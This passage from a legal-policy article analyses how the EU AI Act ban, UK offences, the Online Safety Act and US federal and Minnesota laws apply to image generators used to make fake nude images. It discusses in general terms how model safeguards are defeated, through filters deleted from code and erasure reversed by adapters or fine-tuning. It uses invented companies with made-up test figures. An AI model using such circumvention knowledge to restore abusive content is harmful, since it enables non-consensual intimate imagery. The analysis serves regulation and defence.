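The most workable reading would be to count all the effort a user needs at a given time to restore the content. If that includes gathering pictures, learning to train a model and testing the result, the modification could be significant even though the training itself is short. Once somebody has uploaded an adapter that restores the content, the next user needs almost no effort. Developers would then have the drawback that their legal position depends partly on what strangers upload. The article reduces this problem by treating prevention and correction separately. A regulator could judge prevention by what the developer could foresee at release, and treat an adapter that appears later as reported misuse that calls for a response.

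Fine-tuning can also lead a company to break the ban by accident, because even training on harmless pictures can bring erased content back. A small company that fine-tunes an erased model on fashion photographs and sells the result becomes the provider of a new system. If that system produces nudity of real people again, the company cannot rely only on the original developer's erasure, and it may not know that the erasure no longer works. The ban therefore gives companies that adapt open models a reason to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning.

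### Whether bare weights are an AI system

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits certain AI systems, and a file of weights may not be one. Recital 97 describes models as components that need something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. On that reading, a developer who publishes only weights has supplied a component, and the ban would apply to whoever combines it with a program and offers the result to others. Alexandersson similarly writes that the ban may cover someone who supplies a finished system for making the prohibited material, but that it does not obviously cover distributing the weights.

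Developers rarely publish weights alone, however. A typical image generator release also includes the text encoder, the decoder, a program that runs the denoising steps and instructions for making a first picture. Someone who installs the package can type a prompt and receive an image a few minutes later. Even without a polished interface, that looks much more like a system than a component. Recital 12 supports this view because it mentions open-source releases when discussing how an AI system's developer should correct misuse. The reference would have little purpose if open releases always fell outside the ban, though it could apply only to complete open-source programs.

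Under Alexandersson's reading of the Act, someone who fine-tunes an open model, or makes an adapter for it, to undress people in images is a provider. This is sensible policy, since that person has built the most harmful component. But an adapter does nothing without a base model, so if a complete set of weights is not a system, an adapter is even less of one. A regulator who wants to reach the makers of abusive adapters has to read "system" broadly, which would also cover the developers of the base models.

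A narrow reading of "AI system" would reward developers for leaving out safeguards. A developer who publishes a generator with an interface and a filter has clearly supplied a system and must show that the safeguards are adequate, while a competitor who publishes the same weights with neither could argue that the ban does not apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* recommends using the Commission's separate guidelines on what counts as an AI system to decide how far the Act reaches, but a court would have the final say.

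An open-source licence does not exempt a developer from the ban. Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems under free and open-source licences from most of its rules, but not systems that fall under Article 5. Parliament and the member states put the new ban in Article 5, so the exemption does not cover it. The Apache 2.0 licence on the smaller FLUX.2 klein models therefore does not protect Black Forest Labs. Someone who shares a model purely as a hobby may have a better defence. Under the Act, a product reaches the market only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity, even if it is free, and a student who uploads an experiment may not be acting commercially.

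According to Köver, developers of open models have another protection, because anyone who deliberately removes such a model's safeguards has made a new system and is responsible for it. That person may well be responsible, especially if they offer the altered version to others. But nothing in the new paragraphs of Article 5 releases the original developer, who could also be in breach for supplying safeguards that were too easy to remove.

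### Copies and older models

An adequate safeguard must also correct misuse, which a developer of open-weight models has little power to do. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can quickly fix a weakness for every customer. After an open release, the developer can withdraw the faulty version, publish a better one, and ask hosts to remove copies and abusive adapters, but these steps don't change copies already on people's home computers.

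Under Recital 12, corrective measures have to be reasonable for the specific system, taking into account how the developer released it, "such as open-source releases". A developer therefore does not have to recall files that nobody can trace. The recital contains no comparable allowance for open releases when it comes to prevention, only the general condition that measures should be reasonable for the system.

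A company that knows it cannot repair a model after release has more reason to test it thoroughly beforehand, just as a manufacturer has to get a product right in the factory if customers never bring it back for servicing. This argument is at least as persuasive as the view that an open release carries lighter duties. If weak correction also excused weak prevention, a company could reduce its duties by choosing the form of release that protects victims least.

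Image generators released before 2 December 2026, when the ban starts to apply, get no grace period. The AI Act gives some older systems extra time or exempts them until their design changes. Article 111(2) contains such a rule for high-risk systems, but it expressly leaves Article 5, which contains the ban, unaffected. However, the ban prohibits acts, so it does not cover a company that released a model in 2022, withdrew it in 2024, and did nothing prohibited after the ban began to apply.

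The ban is hard to apply to an older model that its developer still offers for download. The developer could argue that a model is placed on the market only when it is first made available, which happened years ago. Recital 39 of the new Regulation suggests otherwise, because its explanation of the grace period for high-risk systems refers to companies continuing to place further units of an existing type on the market. If each later unit counts separately, each later download might too, and a developer could not keep offering an unprotected model from 2022. Nobody has tested this reasoning on software that people copy rather than buy as physical units. A cautious developer would apply the test to every model it still offers for download, whatever its age.

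The safeguard requirement applies more clearly to a new product built on an old model. A company that launches an app in 2027 using Stable Diffusion 1.5 places a new system on the market and has to provide safeguards for it. This matters because users who wanted explicit images preferred such early versions.

### Three invented releases

The companies and figures below are invented. Each company publishes a complete package that can edit uploaded photographs, so a user needs no special adapter to reproduce a particular person's face. Each company intends its generator for ordinary design work.

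#### A filter that the user can remove

Alder trains a generator on unfiltered pictures and leaves its weights unchanged. It packages the generator with a filter that checks each finished image and blocks nudity. In Alder's tests, the filter stops 99% of attempts to undress someone in a photograph. Without it, 90% of attempts succeed, and a user can switch the filter off by deleting a few lines of code.

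Alder would probably be in breach, because intimate images of real people are a foreseeable result and deleting a few lines is not a significant modification. The recital lists content filters among the safeguards, but the developer must account for easy ways around them, and the easiest one raises the success rate from 1% back to 90%. If Alder ran the same generator and filter on its own website, the 99% figure would mean much more, because customers could not delete the filter.

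Alder's best defence is that it followed normal practice for open models. That may help show what the state of the art was, but a regulator would also want evidence that the safeguard worked, which common practice cannot provide.

#### Erasure that a small adapter reverses

Birch erases nudity from its model's weights and publishes a test in which 1% of attempts to generate it still succeed. Within a month, a stranger uploads a small adapter that raises the success rate to 80%. Birch did not test its model with adapters before release and has no plan for dealing with them.

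If loading the adapter is a significant modification, the regulator would judge the model by its 1% rate. At that rate, a user who makes 100 attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of getting at least one picture, so the regulator could reasonably call the outcome reproducible and then consider the safeguards. Birch could argue that a reduction from 90% to 1% was sufficient under the recital, and it might win.

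If loading the adapter is not a significant modification, the relevant figure is 80%, and Birch's position is much worse. Birch could argue that the adapter did not exist at the time of release. The reply would be that researchers had shown for years that many forms of erasure can be reversed with little training, so somebody was likely to make one. The article also requires safeguards that correct misuse as well as prevent it, and Birch has no means of responding to a report. Erasure alone cannot meet that requirement, however well it works, because it does nothing about abuse discovered later.

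#### Filtering, erasure, tests and a response plan

Cedar filters sexual content out of its training data and then uses erasure to suppress what remains. Before release, an outside laboratory tests the model with ordinary prompts, adversarial prompts, existing adapters and new fine-tuning. Cedar publishes the results, including the finding that an experienced person can restore the content with a day's work. It also sets up an address for reports, searches hosting sites for abusive adapters, asks hosts to remove them and promises to test each new version against the adapters it has found.

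Cedar has the strongest case, because it can demonstrate how its safeguards perform and has a realistic way to correct misuse. At release, a user could restore the content only by training the model, a day's work for an experienced person, which plausibly counts as a significant technical modification. A regulator challenging Cedar would have to argue that the law demands more than any open-weight developer is known to have achieved.

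Cedar's position is still uncertain. Suppose someone spends that day on the training and uploads the resulting adapter, so that other users can restore the content in minutes. Cedar gets the adapter removed from two sites and releases a new version that resists it, but copies of the old model and the adapter continue to circulate. The allowance for open-source releases should protect Cedar if it acted quickly, but less so if it kept offering the old version after learning of the adapter, since it could easily have stopped.

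Publishing tests would not have protected Cedar if the results had been bad. A company that reports an 80% failure rate and releases the model anyway has documented its own breach. This gives developers a reason to avoid the most demanding tests. A regulator could counter that by treating a missing fine-tuning test as a failure to show that a model's safeguards are adequate. Under such a policy, even FLUX.2 would have a gap in its evidence, because Black Forest Labs' outside tests did not measure resistance to fine-tuning or adapters.

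### A vague standard and the draft guidelines

The outcomes for Birch and Cedar depend on words such as "significant", "reasonable", "adequate" and "reliably". The Regulation defines none of them, so a developer can read it all and still not know whether a release is lawful. Because fines can reach €35 million, some developers will erase far more than the law requires or refuse to offer their models in Europe. Large companies can pay lawyers to manage that risk, but volunteers usually cannot. Köver reports a related warning from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse.

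Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the new EU rules to go further and cover the misuse of open-weight models. For *Targeted and Ignored*, they searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Manipulated images of only eight were still online, and many of the other cases were pages that used a politician's name to advertise nudifying tools. The safeguard test arguably covers misuse of open-weight models already, but only if regulators accept that an open release is a system and that simple modifications do not excuse its developer.

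The best argument for flexible wording is the short history of erasure. If the EU had written a list of approved methods in 2023, ESD would have been an obvious candidate, but later tests exposed its weaknesses. Companies that used ESD would have stayed protected until lawmakers amended the list, which can take years in the EU. Under a standard tied to the state of the art, a method stops being acceptable as soon as the evidence shows it is inadequate. The drawback is that developers must follow the research, and a model that passed on the day of its release may look inadequate when the developer issues the next version.

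Flexible wording can also become clearer with use. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches, naming the company and any penalty. It can accept commitments from a company and make them binding, so a developer might settle a case by agreeing to specific tests. After a few such decisions, other developers would have examples to follow. Until then, the first companies investigated will bear most of the burden of finding out what the wording means.

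The European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban on the day it took effect. According to the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, they explain how the ban works in practice and supplement its earlier guidelines on prohibited AI practices. Anyone can comment until 8 January 2027, so the text may still change. The Commission acknowledges that the earlier guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. A developer who followed the final guidelines would still have a good argument against a large fine, because the AI Act now requires member states to take the Commission's guidelines into account when setting penalty rules.

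Developers, hosts and victims' groups can use the consultation to press the Commission for definite answers while it can still give them. Most usefully, the Commission could state plainly whether loading a ready-made adapter counts as a significant technical modification. If it does not, developers who rely on erasure will have to test it against adapters before release. If it does, many open models will pass even though an ordinary user can undo their safeguards in a few minutes.

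## British offences and the Online Safety Act

Britain uses criminal offences and regulation rather than a single ban like the one in the EU's AI Act. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April 2026, creates two criminal offences for people who make or supply tools for generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or fake intimate images of adults. The older Online Safety Act, which the communications regulator Ofcom enforces, places separate duties on websites and apps. Concept erasure matters more to the criminal offences than to Ofcom's rules, which mostly concern companies that run a service for other people.

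### Tools made for creating CSAM

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt "a thing" for creating CSAM or for helping someone create it. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. The Act calls such a thing a CSA image-generator, and "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form. Model weights and adapters both fit that description, so a British court would not have to decide whether bare weights are an "AI system".

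The maximum sentence is five years in prison. If a company commits the offence, a director or manager who consented or connived is also guilty. The offence also covers British citizens and companies acting abroad. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland, but the Scottish one leaves out cartoons and other images that do not look like photographs.

On 25 August 2026, the official online text still listed section 72 as not in force. Making, possessing and sharing the images was already a crime, but according to the government's factsheet on the child abuse measures in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, models fine-tuned to produce them were not illegal. The factsheet describes offenders who train ordinary models on abuse imagery, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found one web page that linked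 to models reproducing the likenesses of 128 named victims.

People charged with possessing, supplying or offering a CSA image-generator have a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. Someone who received one without asking for it, and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, has a defence to possession. Neither defence applies to making or adapting a generator. Other defences protect criminal investigators, the intelligence services and Ofcom, and ministers can authorise some organisations to test models.

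The "no cause to suspect" defence could matter to a small company that builds a design app on a downloaded fine-tuned model, unaware that the model's maker had trained it on abuse imagery. The company would have to show that nothing about the model, such as its name, its description or other users' comments, should have made the company suspicious. Erasing nudity from the model before selling the app might not be enough, because the offence depends on what somebody made the model for, but it would at least be evidence that the company intended a different use.

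Hosts have their own protection. A site that stores a user's file does not commit the offence if it did not know at the time of the upload that the file was a CSA image-generator, and if it promptly removes the file or blocks access on learning what it is. The protection does not apply if the user was acting under the site's authority or control. Because the protection depends on actual knowledge, a host does not lose it merely by failing to inspect uploads, so section 72 gives a careless site little reason to start inspecting them.

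### Erasure as evidence of purpose

None of the defences in section 72 concerns safeguards, so a developer cannot answer a charge simply by proving that it erased nudity from the model. But the prosecution has to prove that somebody made or adapted the model to create CSAM or help create it, and erasure is evidence against that. A company that filtered sexual content out of its training data, erased what remained and kept records of both would be hard to portray as having made its model for that purpose.

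The value of this evidence depends only loosely on how much of the content remains after erasure. A developer who used Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023 and removed 83% of the nudity was trying to do the same thing as one who removes 99% with a newer method. That difference could decide a case under the EU ban, because the safeguards have to work, but under section 72 a poor result matters mainly if it casts doubt on the developer's sincerity. If a company knew its erasure had failed and told customers how to reverse it, the erasure would be evidence against the company.

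A developer who erases nothing is not guilty for that reason alone. A general image generator that has learned to draw children and adult nudity may be able to combine them, but that does not mean it was made to do so. The government takes the same view in its factsheet, which says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and describes the target as offenders who optimise models specifically for creating CSAM. On that reading, the early versions of Stable Diffusion would not be CSA image-generators, even though their training data contained abuse images, because Stability AI did not build them for that use.

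A factsheet does not bind a court. Section 72 contains no exemption for developers and does not explain how to establish what a model is for. A court would probably look at the training images, the file's name, how its maker advertised it and what the maker told others about it. The word "facilitating" widens the offence to cover a tool that helps with one step of the work without producing the finished picture, but somebody must still have made or adapted the tool for that use.

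### Adapters that restore the content

An adapter trained on abuse images to produce more of them is a clear case. Its maker, anyone who sells it and anyone who knowingly keeps a copy could all be guilty, whatever base model it works with. A stranger's reversal of the erasure would not make the base model's developer guilty, because the stranger made the adapter and the original model's purpose has not changed.

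An adapter that restores only adult nudity is harder to classify. Its maker may have trained it entirely on lawful pictures of adults, and most people who download it may want to make similar pictures. But it also restores to an erased model one of the abilities that an abuser would combine to make CSAM. That alone probably does not make it a CSA image-generator, because the maker intended a lawful use. A court could reach the opposite conclusion about an identical file if its maker had designed it for members of an abuse forum and advertised it there, and no test of the weights could distinguish the two cases.

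Section 75 of the Act extends the existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to cover advice on creating CSAM. It was also not in force in late August 2026. A guide to undoing a model's erasure so that it can produce abuse images would plausibly fall within the extended offence. A scientific paper that measures how often erasure fails normally would not, because it gives no advice about creating abuse images.

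### Generators of fake intimate images

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a generator of "purported intimate images". These are, roughly, pictures that look like photographs or film of a real adult in an intimate state but are not genuine. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. As with section 72, the offence covers British companies acting abroad and managers who consent to it, and hosts are protected if they promptly remove such a tool once they know about it.

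This offence does not cover possession, so someone who only keeps a nudifying model on a home computer does not commit it. Using the model may still be a crime. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought into force, on 6 February 2026, separate offences of creating a purported intimate image of an adult and asking someone else to create one.

Unlike section 72, section 99 includes a test of purpose. A person supplies something for use as such a generator if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was supplied for that use, so a developer's private intentions are not decisive. Someone who sells an app that removes clothes from photographs cannot avoid the offence by calling it a fashion tool if its advertisements and sample pictures show its actual purpose.

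The section also counts a tool as a generator of intimate images even if everyone shown in them has consented. Consent is relevant only to the defence, which requires the accused to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make such images without consent. A website that makes nude pictures of its own customers could try to meet this requirement by checking that the person in each photograph is the customer. A developer who publishes a downloadable model for the same purpose cannot make that check, and erasing nudity from the model would leave it unable to make the pictures it was built to make.

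#### The police guidance and general-purpose models

The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives the police ten pages of guidance on the new offence, its defences and the protection for hosts. The department published it on 15 October for chief officers in territorial forces and in the transport, defence and nuclear police. It may also be relevant to other criminal justice agencies and victim support organisations. The guidance is non-statutory, so it cannot change what a court has to decide.

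Section 99 neither mentions nor exempts general-purpose image generators. Whether it covers one depends on what a reasonable person would think the developer was supplying. Most people would say that a model sold for advertising, illustration and photo editing is for those things, even if some customers use it to undress people in images.

The invented company Alder, whose design model came with a nudity filter that users could delete, would probably breach the EU ban. A British case would be much harder to prove, because the prosecutor would first have to persuade a jury or magistrates that Alder supplied its design software "for use as" a generator of intimate images.

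The answer could change after release, because the law covers supplying a model as well as making one. If Alder learned that most downloads came from forums devoted to undressing women, and responded by advertising there, a reasonable person would have good grounds to think that Alder was supplying the model for that use. The case would be less clear if Alder kept offering the model but did nothing to attract those customers.

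#### All reasonable steps

If the prosecution proves that a developer supplied such a generator, the developer has to prove the defence. In English criminal law, that normally means showing that it is more likely true than not. Because the defence requires all reasonable measures, a developer who took several could still fail if the court identified another they hadn't taken.

Erasure is an obvious candidate because it is quick. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) takes less than a minute on an older model, so a prosecutor could ask why a company that spent months training a generator did not use it. The company would have a better answer if erasure would have badly damaged lawful pictures, as some methods do. It could also point out that UCE is easy to reverse, but that is also a reason to use a stronger method.

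Erasure would also not be enough to show that a developer had taken every reasonable step. A small adapter reversed the erasure by Birch, the invented company, which had not tested its model against adapters and had no plan for dealing with them. Both steps were affordable, and published research had already shown why they were needed. Cedar, which filtered its data, erased what remained, commissioned outside tests and searched for abusive adapters, would be in a far stronger position.

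In practice, probably neither company would need the defence. If a developer has removed most nudity from a general-purpose model, few people would think it was supplying a generator of intimate images. Erasure is therefore likely to help most at the earlier stage, as evidence of what the model is for. The companies that most need the defence sell products meant to make intimate images, and they cannot erase nudity without giving up that business.

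An adapter is also a "thing", so it needs to be considered separately. One that undresses people in photographs would normally be covered, since that is all it does. One that reproduces a named woman's face could be used to make a lawful portrait or a sexual picture of her. If its maker advertised it with explicit samples, or paired it with a second adapter that restores the model's ability to generate nudity, those circumstances would point to the sexual use. It would be harder to prosecute the maker of an adapter that only restores that ability and is offered for pictures of invented people.

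Neither section 72 nor section 99 requires a developer to test a model before release. The IWF wants companies to do so, and in July the National Crime Agency (2026) repeated its call for them to evaluate and safeguard image generators before release. British criminal law gives developers of general-purpose models a reason to do this work but does not directly require it.

### Which services the Online Safety Act covers

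The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates internet services that have enough connection with the UK, wherever the company behind them is based. It covers search services and services where people can come across content that other users have posted ("user-to-user services"). It also covers sites that publish or display their own pornography, and requires them to keep children out with effective age checks.

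User-to-user and search services must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content through them, take proportionate measures to reduce that risk, and remove such content once they know about it. They must also manage the risk that people will use them to commit or assist "priority offences", which Parliament considers especially serious. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) reports that creating or requesting a fake intimate image of an adult will become a priority offence.

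Whether an image generator is covered depends on how people get access to it.

| Arrangement | Position under the Online Safety Act |
|---|---|
| A developer offers weights for download on its own website | Normally outside the Act |
| A site lets members upload models, adapters and sample pictures | Covered as a user-to-user service |
| A website makes pictures that only the customer sees | Normally outside, unless it searches other sites or produces pornography |
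| The same website adds a public gallery for customers' pictures | Covered for what customers share |
| A website turns ordinary photographs into pornography | Covered as a publisher of pornography, with a duty to check ages |

A developer who only publishes weights is normally outside the Act because visitors to its website download the developer's own file and do not encounter content from other users. If the developer adds a forum where people exchange adapters and pictures, only the forum is a user-to-user service. If the developer uploads the weights to somebody else's site, most of the duties fall on that site's operator.

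A model-sharing site clearly has to deal with illegal pictures that members post as samples, but its duties regarding the models themselves are less clear. The Act defines content to include data of any kind, so a file of weights can be content. It is illegal content only if sharing or possessing it amounts to a relevant offence. An adapter made for producing CSAM could meet that test once section 72 is in force, but an ordinary model that some members misuse would not.

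The duty on priority offences may be more useful. A site could be helping people make fake intimate images even if every file on it is lawful to share, for example by hosting hundreds of adapters that reproduce private individuals' faces alongside models that readily generate nudity. Its risk assessment should address that combination. The site could rate the risk lower if erasure is effective in the models it offers, provided it also considered the adapters that reverse the erasure. At least one model-sharing site has blocked British users rather than take on duties of this kind.

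Ofcom can demand information, open an investigation and issue a provisional notice of a suspected breach. If it confirms the breach, it can order the company to take specific steps and impose a fine. The maximum fine is 10% of the company's global revenue, according to Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026). That could be more than the EU's limit of 7% for the same company, but the duties it enforces concern how the service operates, not what a model's weights can produce.

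### Whether Ofcom gives credit for a safer model

Ofcom publishes codes of practice that list recommended measures. A service that adopts the measures relevant to a duty counts as complying with it, which makes the codes a safe harbour. A service may choose another approach, but must then show that its own measures meet the duty.

Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a running record of Ofcom's work, says the codes on illegal content cover governance, moderation, complaints, recommendation systems, safety settings and user controls. These measures concern what a service does with its users' content, and none involves changing a model's weights. A model-sharing site therefore could not claim the protection of the codes because it accepted only models with content erased from their weights.

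Ofcom announced in May that it would add a recommendation to its codes for certain services to use hash matching to detect intimate image abuse (*Statement*, 2026), and the measures took effect on 30 September. Hash matching compares uploaded pictures with a database of hashes of known abusive images. It can stop a fake nude from spreading after a victim has reported it, but it cannot recognise a picture that a generator has just made, because nobody has added its hash to the database. Erasure works earlier, when someone tries to make the image, so neither technique can replace the other.

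Ofcom's approach to age checks suggests how it might treat a safeguard that somebody else built. In May 2026, Pornhub introduced an age-check process that relies on signals from Apple. In September, Ofcom opened an investigation into whether Pornhub's operator had examined the process carefully enough before adopting it. Reed Smith notes that, under Ofcom's guidance, a service remains responsible for its age checks even when another company carries them out. Ofcom also advises services to ask suppliers how they test their products and how users might get around them.

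If Ofcom applied the reasoning in its age-check guidance to image generation, an online service could not rely on a developer's statement that its model no longer produces nudity. It would have to ask the developer how often the model still does so and which inputs were tested, then check whether the protection survived the service's own fine-tuning. Because its customers cannot retrain the model, the service could count erasure as one layer of protection alongside filters and account checks. This is an inference, however, because the guidance concerns different duties and is not about erasure.

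### Reported images and the 48-hour limit

Section 100 of the Crime and Policing Act added a removal duty to the Online Safety Act, also from 29 June 2026. User-to-user services must have proportionate systems designed to take down a reported intimate image as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 48 hours after the report. The duty also covers any other copies the service identifies as the same or substantially the same. Within the same period, search services must stop people from finding the image through their results.

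The person in the picture, or somebody acting for them, can make the report. A valid report must identify the content, give contact details and declare that it is made in good faith. The service may refuse if it considers that the picture is not an intimate image shared without consent, or that the reporter has no connection with the person shown. It must also offer a faster complaints procedure for people who have made such reports.

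Erasure does not affect this duty, because the service must treat a reported picture the same way whatever produced it. A woman whose colleague posts a fake nude of her might also want a hosting site to remove the adapter he trained on her face. The 48-hour duty probably does not cover that, because it applies to content that amounts to the crime of sharing an intimate image, and an adapter contains numbers that help a model produce many different images. It may not help her that British laws on abusive images often include data "capable of conversion" into a picture, which arguably describes an adapter. The law on CSAM already had wording of that kind when the government concluded that fine-tuned models were not illegal, which is why it proposed section 72. She would have a better case under the intimate image generator offence, since a host that knows an adapter is such a generator must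 promptly remove it to keep its protection.

If Ofcom confirms a breach and orders a service to meet its duties on intimate images, failing to comply without a reasonable excuse is a criminal offence. Ministers can approve "trusted flaggers" to report images for victims, and can set up a register of intimate images that services would have to block. Osborne Clarke puts the maximum penalty under the register scheme at £3 million. Ofcom planned to consult by the end of 2026 on how its codes should reflect the 48-hour limit.

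### Enforcement so far

Before the new offence, Ofcom's main tool against nudification sites was the rule on age checks. In November 2025, it fined Itai Tech, the operator of one such site, £50,000 for failing to keep children from its pornographic content. That duty applies whether or not the people pictured consented, so a site with effective age checks could have met it while still making nude images of people without their consent.

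Ofcom has used the same rule against ordinary pornography sites, sometimes with much larger fines. Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom keeps busy with online safety investigations* (2026) reports fines of £1.35 million for 8579 LLC and £800,000 for Kick Online Entertainment. It also describes a provisional notice against the message board 4chan, partly for failing to carry out a suitable assessment of illegal content. That allegation is closer to what a model-sharing site might face, because it is more likely to have overlooked its adapters' risks than to have broken a rule written specifically about them.

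In September 2026, Ofcom turned to the spread of intimate images. Its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) concentrates on adult sites and messaging services, where Ofcom considers the risk particularly high. According to Reed Smith, Ofcom contacted 25 services, several of which began adopting StopNCII, a hash-matching system, while several others blocked British users. On 26 October, Ofcom opened its first investigations under the programme, into an image-hosting service and a content-sharing service that it did not name. Both concern risk assessments and the failure to use hash matching or an alternative.

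Ofcom does not always open a formal case. After it raised concerns in April 2026 about how the file-sharing service Transfer.it handled CSAM, the operator revised its risk assessment and introduced hash matching that also recognises close copies. Ofcom took no further action at that stage. A model-sharing site that responded quickly to similar concerns might be treated the same way, but it would have to change how it runs the service, because erasure in some of the models it hosts would not show how it deals with the others.

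### AI chatbots and other AI services

The Online Safety Act was written for sites where people share or search for content, so it is poorly suited to private image generation. According to Osborne Clarke, Ofcom's position is that the Act does not cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot and it neither searches several websites or databases nor generates pornography. X is a user-to-user service because people post pictures there, but its chatbot, Grok, could also make a picture for a single user. Stephenson Harwood writes that Ofcom acknowledged it lacked sufficient powers to act against Grok's nudification tool.

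In March 2026, the House of Lords approved amendments that would have made it a criminal offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) predicted that the government would oppose them because it preferred to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services.

The Crime and Policing Act lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act through regulations to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or assist priority offences. These powers would let ministers rewrite much of the regime without a new Act of Parliament, and Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* quotes a critic who objected to using such wide-ranging powers for this purpose. In June 2026, Osborne Clarke described the power as only laying the groundwork.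 In October, Ofcom declined to recommend adding chatbot content to its list of material harmful to children, partly because new legislation might deal with it.

The definition of an AI service covers internet services that can produce AI-generated content, even if this is only one of their features. An online image generator would easily qualify, even if each customer used it privately and the pictures were not pornographic. Regulations could then require its operator to assess and reduce the risk of illegal images, and erasure would be one way to reduce it.

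A model running offline on a home computer is not an internet service, so its developer could remain outside the extended rules unless they also offered an online version, such as a demonstration page. The developer could combine erasure with a filter that visitors to that page cannot remove. The downloadable file would have only the protection in its weights, and the criminal offences would still be the main British law that applied to it.

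## The Take It Down Act and Minnesota's nudification law

The US federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish fake intimate images and requires online platforms to remove them at the request of the person shown. Minnesota's House File 1606 bans companies from offering tools that make such images. It took effect on 1 August 2026, and a federal appeals court put it on hold two months later. Concept erasure does not affect the federal duty to remove images. It could matter under the Minnesota law, although that law contains no defence for developers who took reasonable precautions.

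### The federal crime

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which the president signed on 19 May 2025, makes it an offence to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online. It covers real photographs and "digital forgeries", meaning intimate images that were made or altered with AI or other technology and that a reasonable person could not tell apart from a real picture of the person shown.

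If a forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent to its publication and had not voluntarily exposed in public what the picture shows. They must also prove that the picture is not a matter of public concern and that publishing it caused harm or was meant to. If the forgery shows a child, they must instead prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The offence does not cover images that already count as child pornography under older federal law.

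The maximum sentence is two years in prison for an image of an adult and three for an image of a child. Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime. Agreeing to the creation of an image does not count as agreeing to its publication.

A man who uses a model to make a nude picture of a colleague and keeps it on his own computer does not commit the Take It Down Act's publication offence. The model's developer does not commit it either, having published only the model. In Britain, creating the picture may itself be a crime.

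### Removal within 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, platforms covered by the Act have had to offer a way to request the removal of an intimate image. A valid request must be in writing and contain:

- a physical or electronic signature from the person shown, or from someone authorised to act for them
- enough information to find the image
- a short statement of the person's good-faith belief that the image is not consensual
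- contact details

The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The British duty also covers copies that are substantially the same, so a cropped version that a British service would have to remove might need a second request in the United States. A platform that removes an image in good faith is protected from legal claims even if the image turns out to be lawful.

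The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty, including against nonprofits. In guidance for businesses, the FTC (2026) warns of civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. It has also opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for making them.

The FTC has sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer AI tools for manipulating images and appeared to lack a proper removal process, according to GRC Report's *FTC Escalates Take It Down Enforcement With New Warnings*. In its template for letters to "nudify" services, the FTC says its staff have reason to believe the recipient is a covered platform and has not complied. These letters are allegations, and a company that disagrees can still argue in court that the Act does not apply to it.

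As with the British 48-hour duty, erasure might reduce the number of requests a platform receives, but it cannot satisfy the duty to remove images. Suppose a social network erases nudity from its image generator so thoroughly that no test can recover it. A member then uses a different model to make a fake nude of his neighbour and posts it on the network. If she sends a valid request at noon on Monday, the network must remove the picture by noon on Wednesday, however safe its own generator is.

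Conversely, a nudifying service could set up a good removal process and meet this duty while still making fake nudes for its customers.

### Models and model-sharing sites under the federal Act

The removal duty probably does not extend to model files, for much the same reason as in Britain. A request has to identify an intimate image of the person that somebody has published on the platform, and an adapter is not a picture. A lawyer could argue that an adapter trained on a woman's photographs is her image in another form, especially if it reproduces one of them almost exactly. But the definition of a digital forgery depends on how the image looks to a reasonable person, which is hard to apply to a file that nobody can look at. No court is known to have decided the point.

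A site where members share models is more likely to fall under the Take It Down Act. The Act applies to public websites and apps that primarily provide a forum for user-generated content, "including messages, videos, images, games, and audio files". Models are not on that list, but the word "including" suggests that the list is incomplete, and games, which are on it, are also software. A site could argue that it is mainly a software library and that its pictures are secondary. The Free Speech Coalition, the trade association for the American adult industry, advises in its *Reminder* that any platform hosting user uploads should assume the Act covers it.

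If the Act covers such a site, the removal duty applies to the pictures its members post. A woman who finds ten fake nudes advertising an adapter that generates her likeness could have the pictures removed within two days, but probably not the adapter.

A developer who offers only its own models for download is probably outside the Act, because it does not run a forum. Online generators are harder to classify if only the customer sees each picture, since the duty concerns published images. But the Act also covers services that make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) available as a regular part of their business, which may include many nudifying apps.

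### What Minnesota's law prohibits

Minnesota's law applies before anyone publishes an image. At a legislative hearing in February 2026, three women described what happened after a man they knew used AI to make sexual images of them. One said he had done the same to more than 80 other women, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Only one legislator voted against the bill, and the governor signed it on 7 May.

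The Minnesota Legislature's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service. They must not let users access, download or use it to "nudify" a picture or video, or nudify one for a user. Nobody may advertise such a service.

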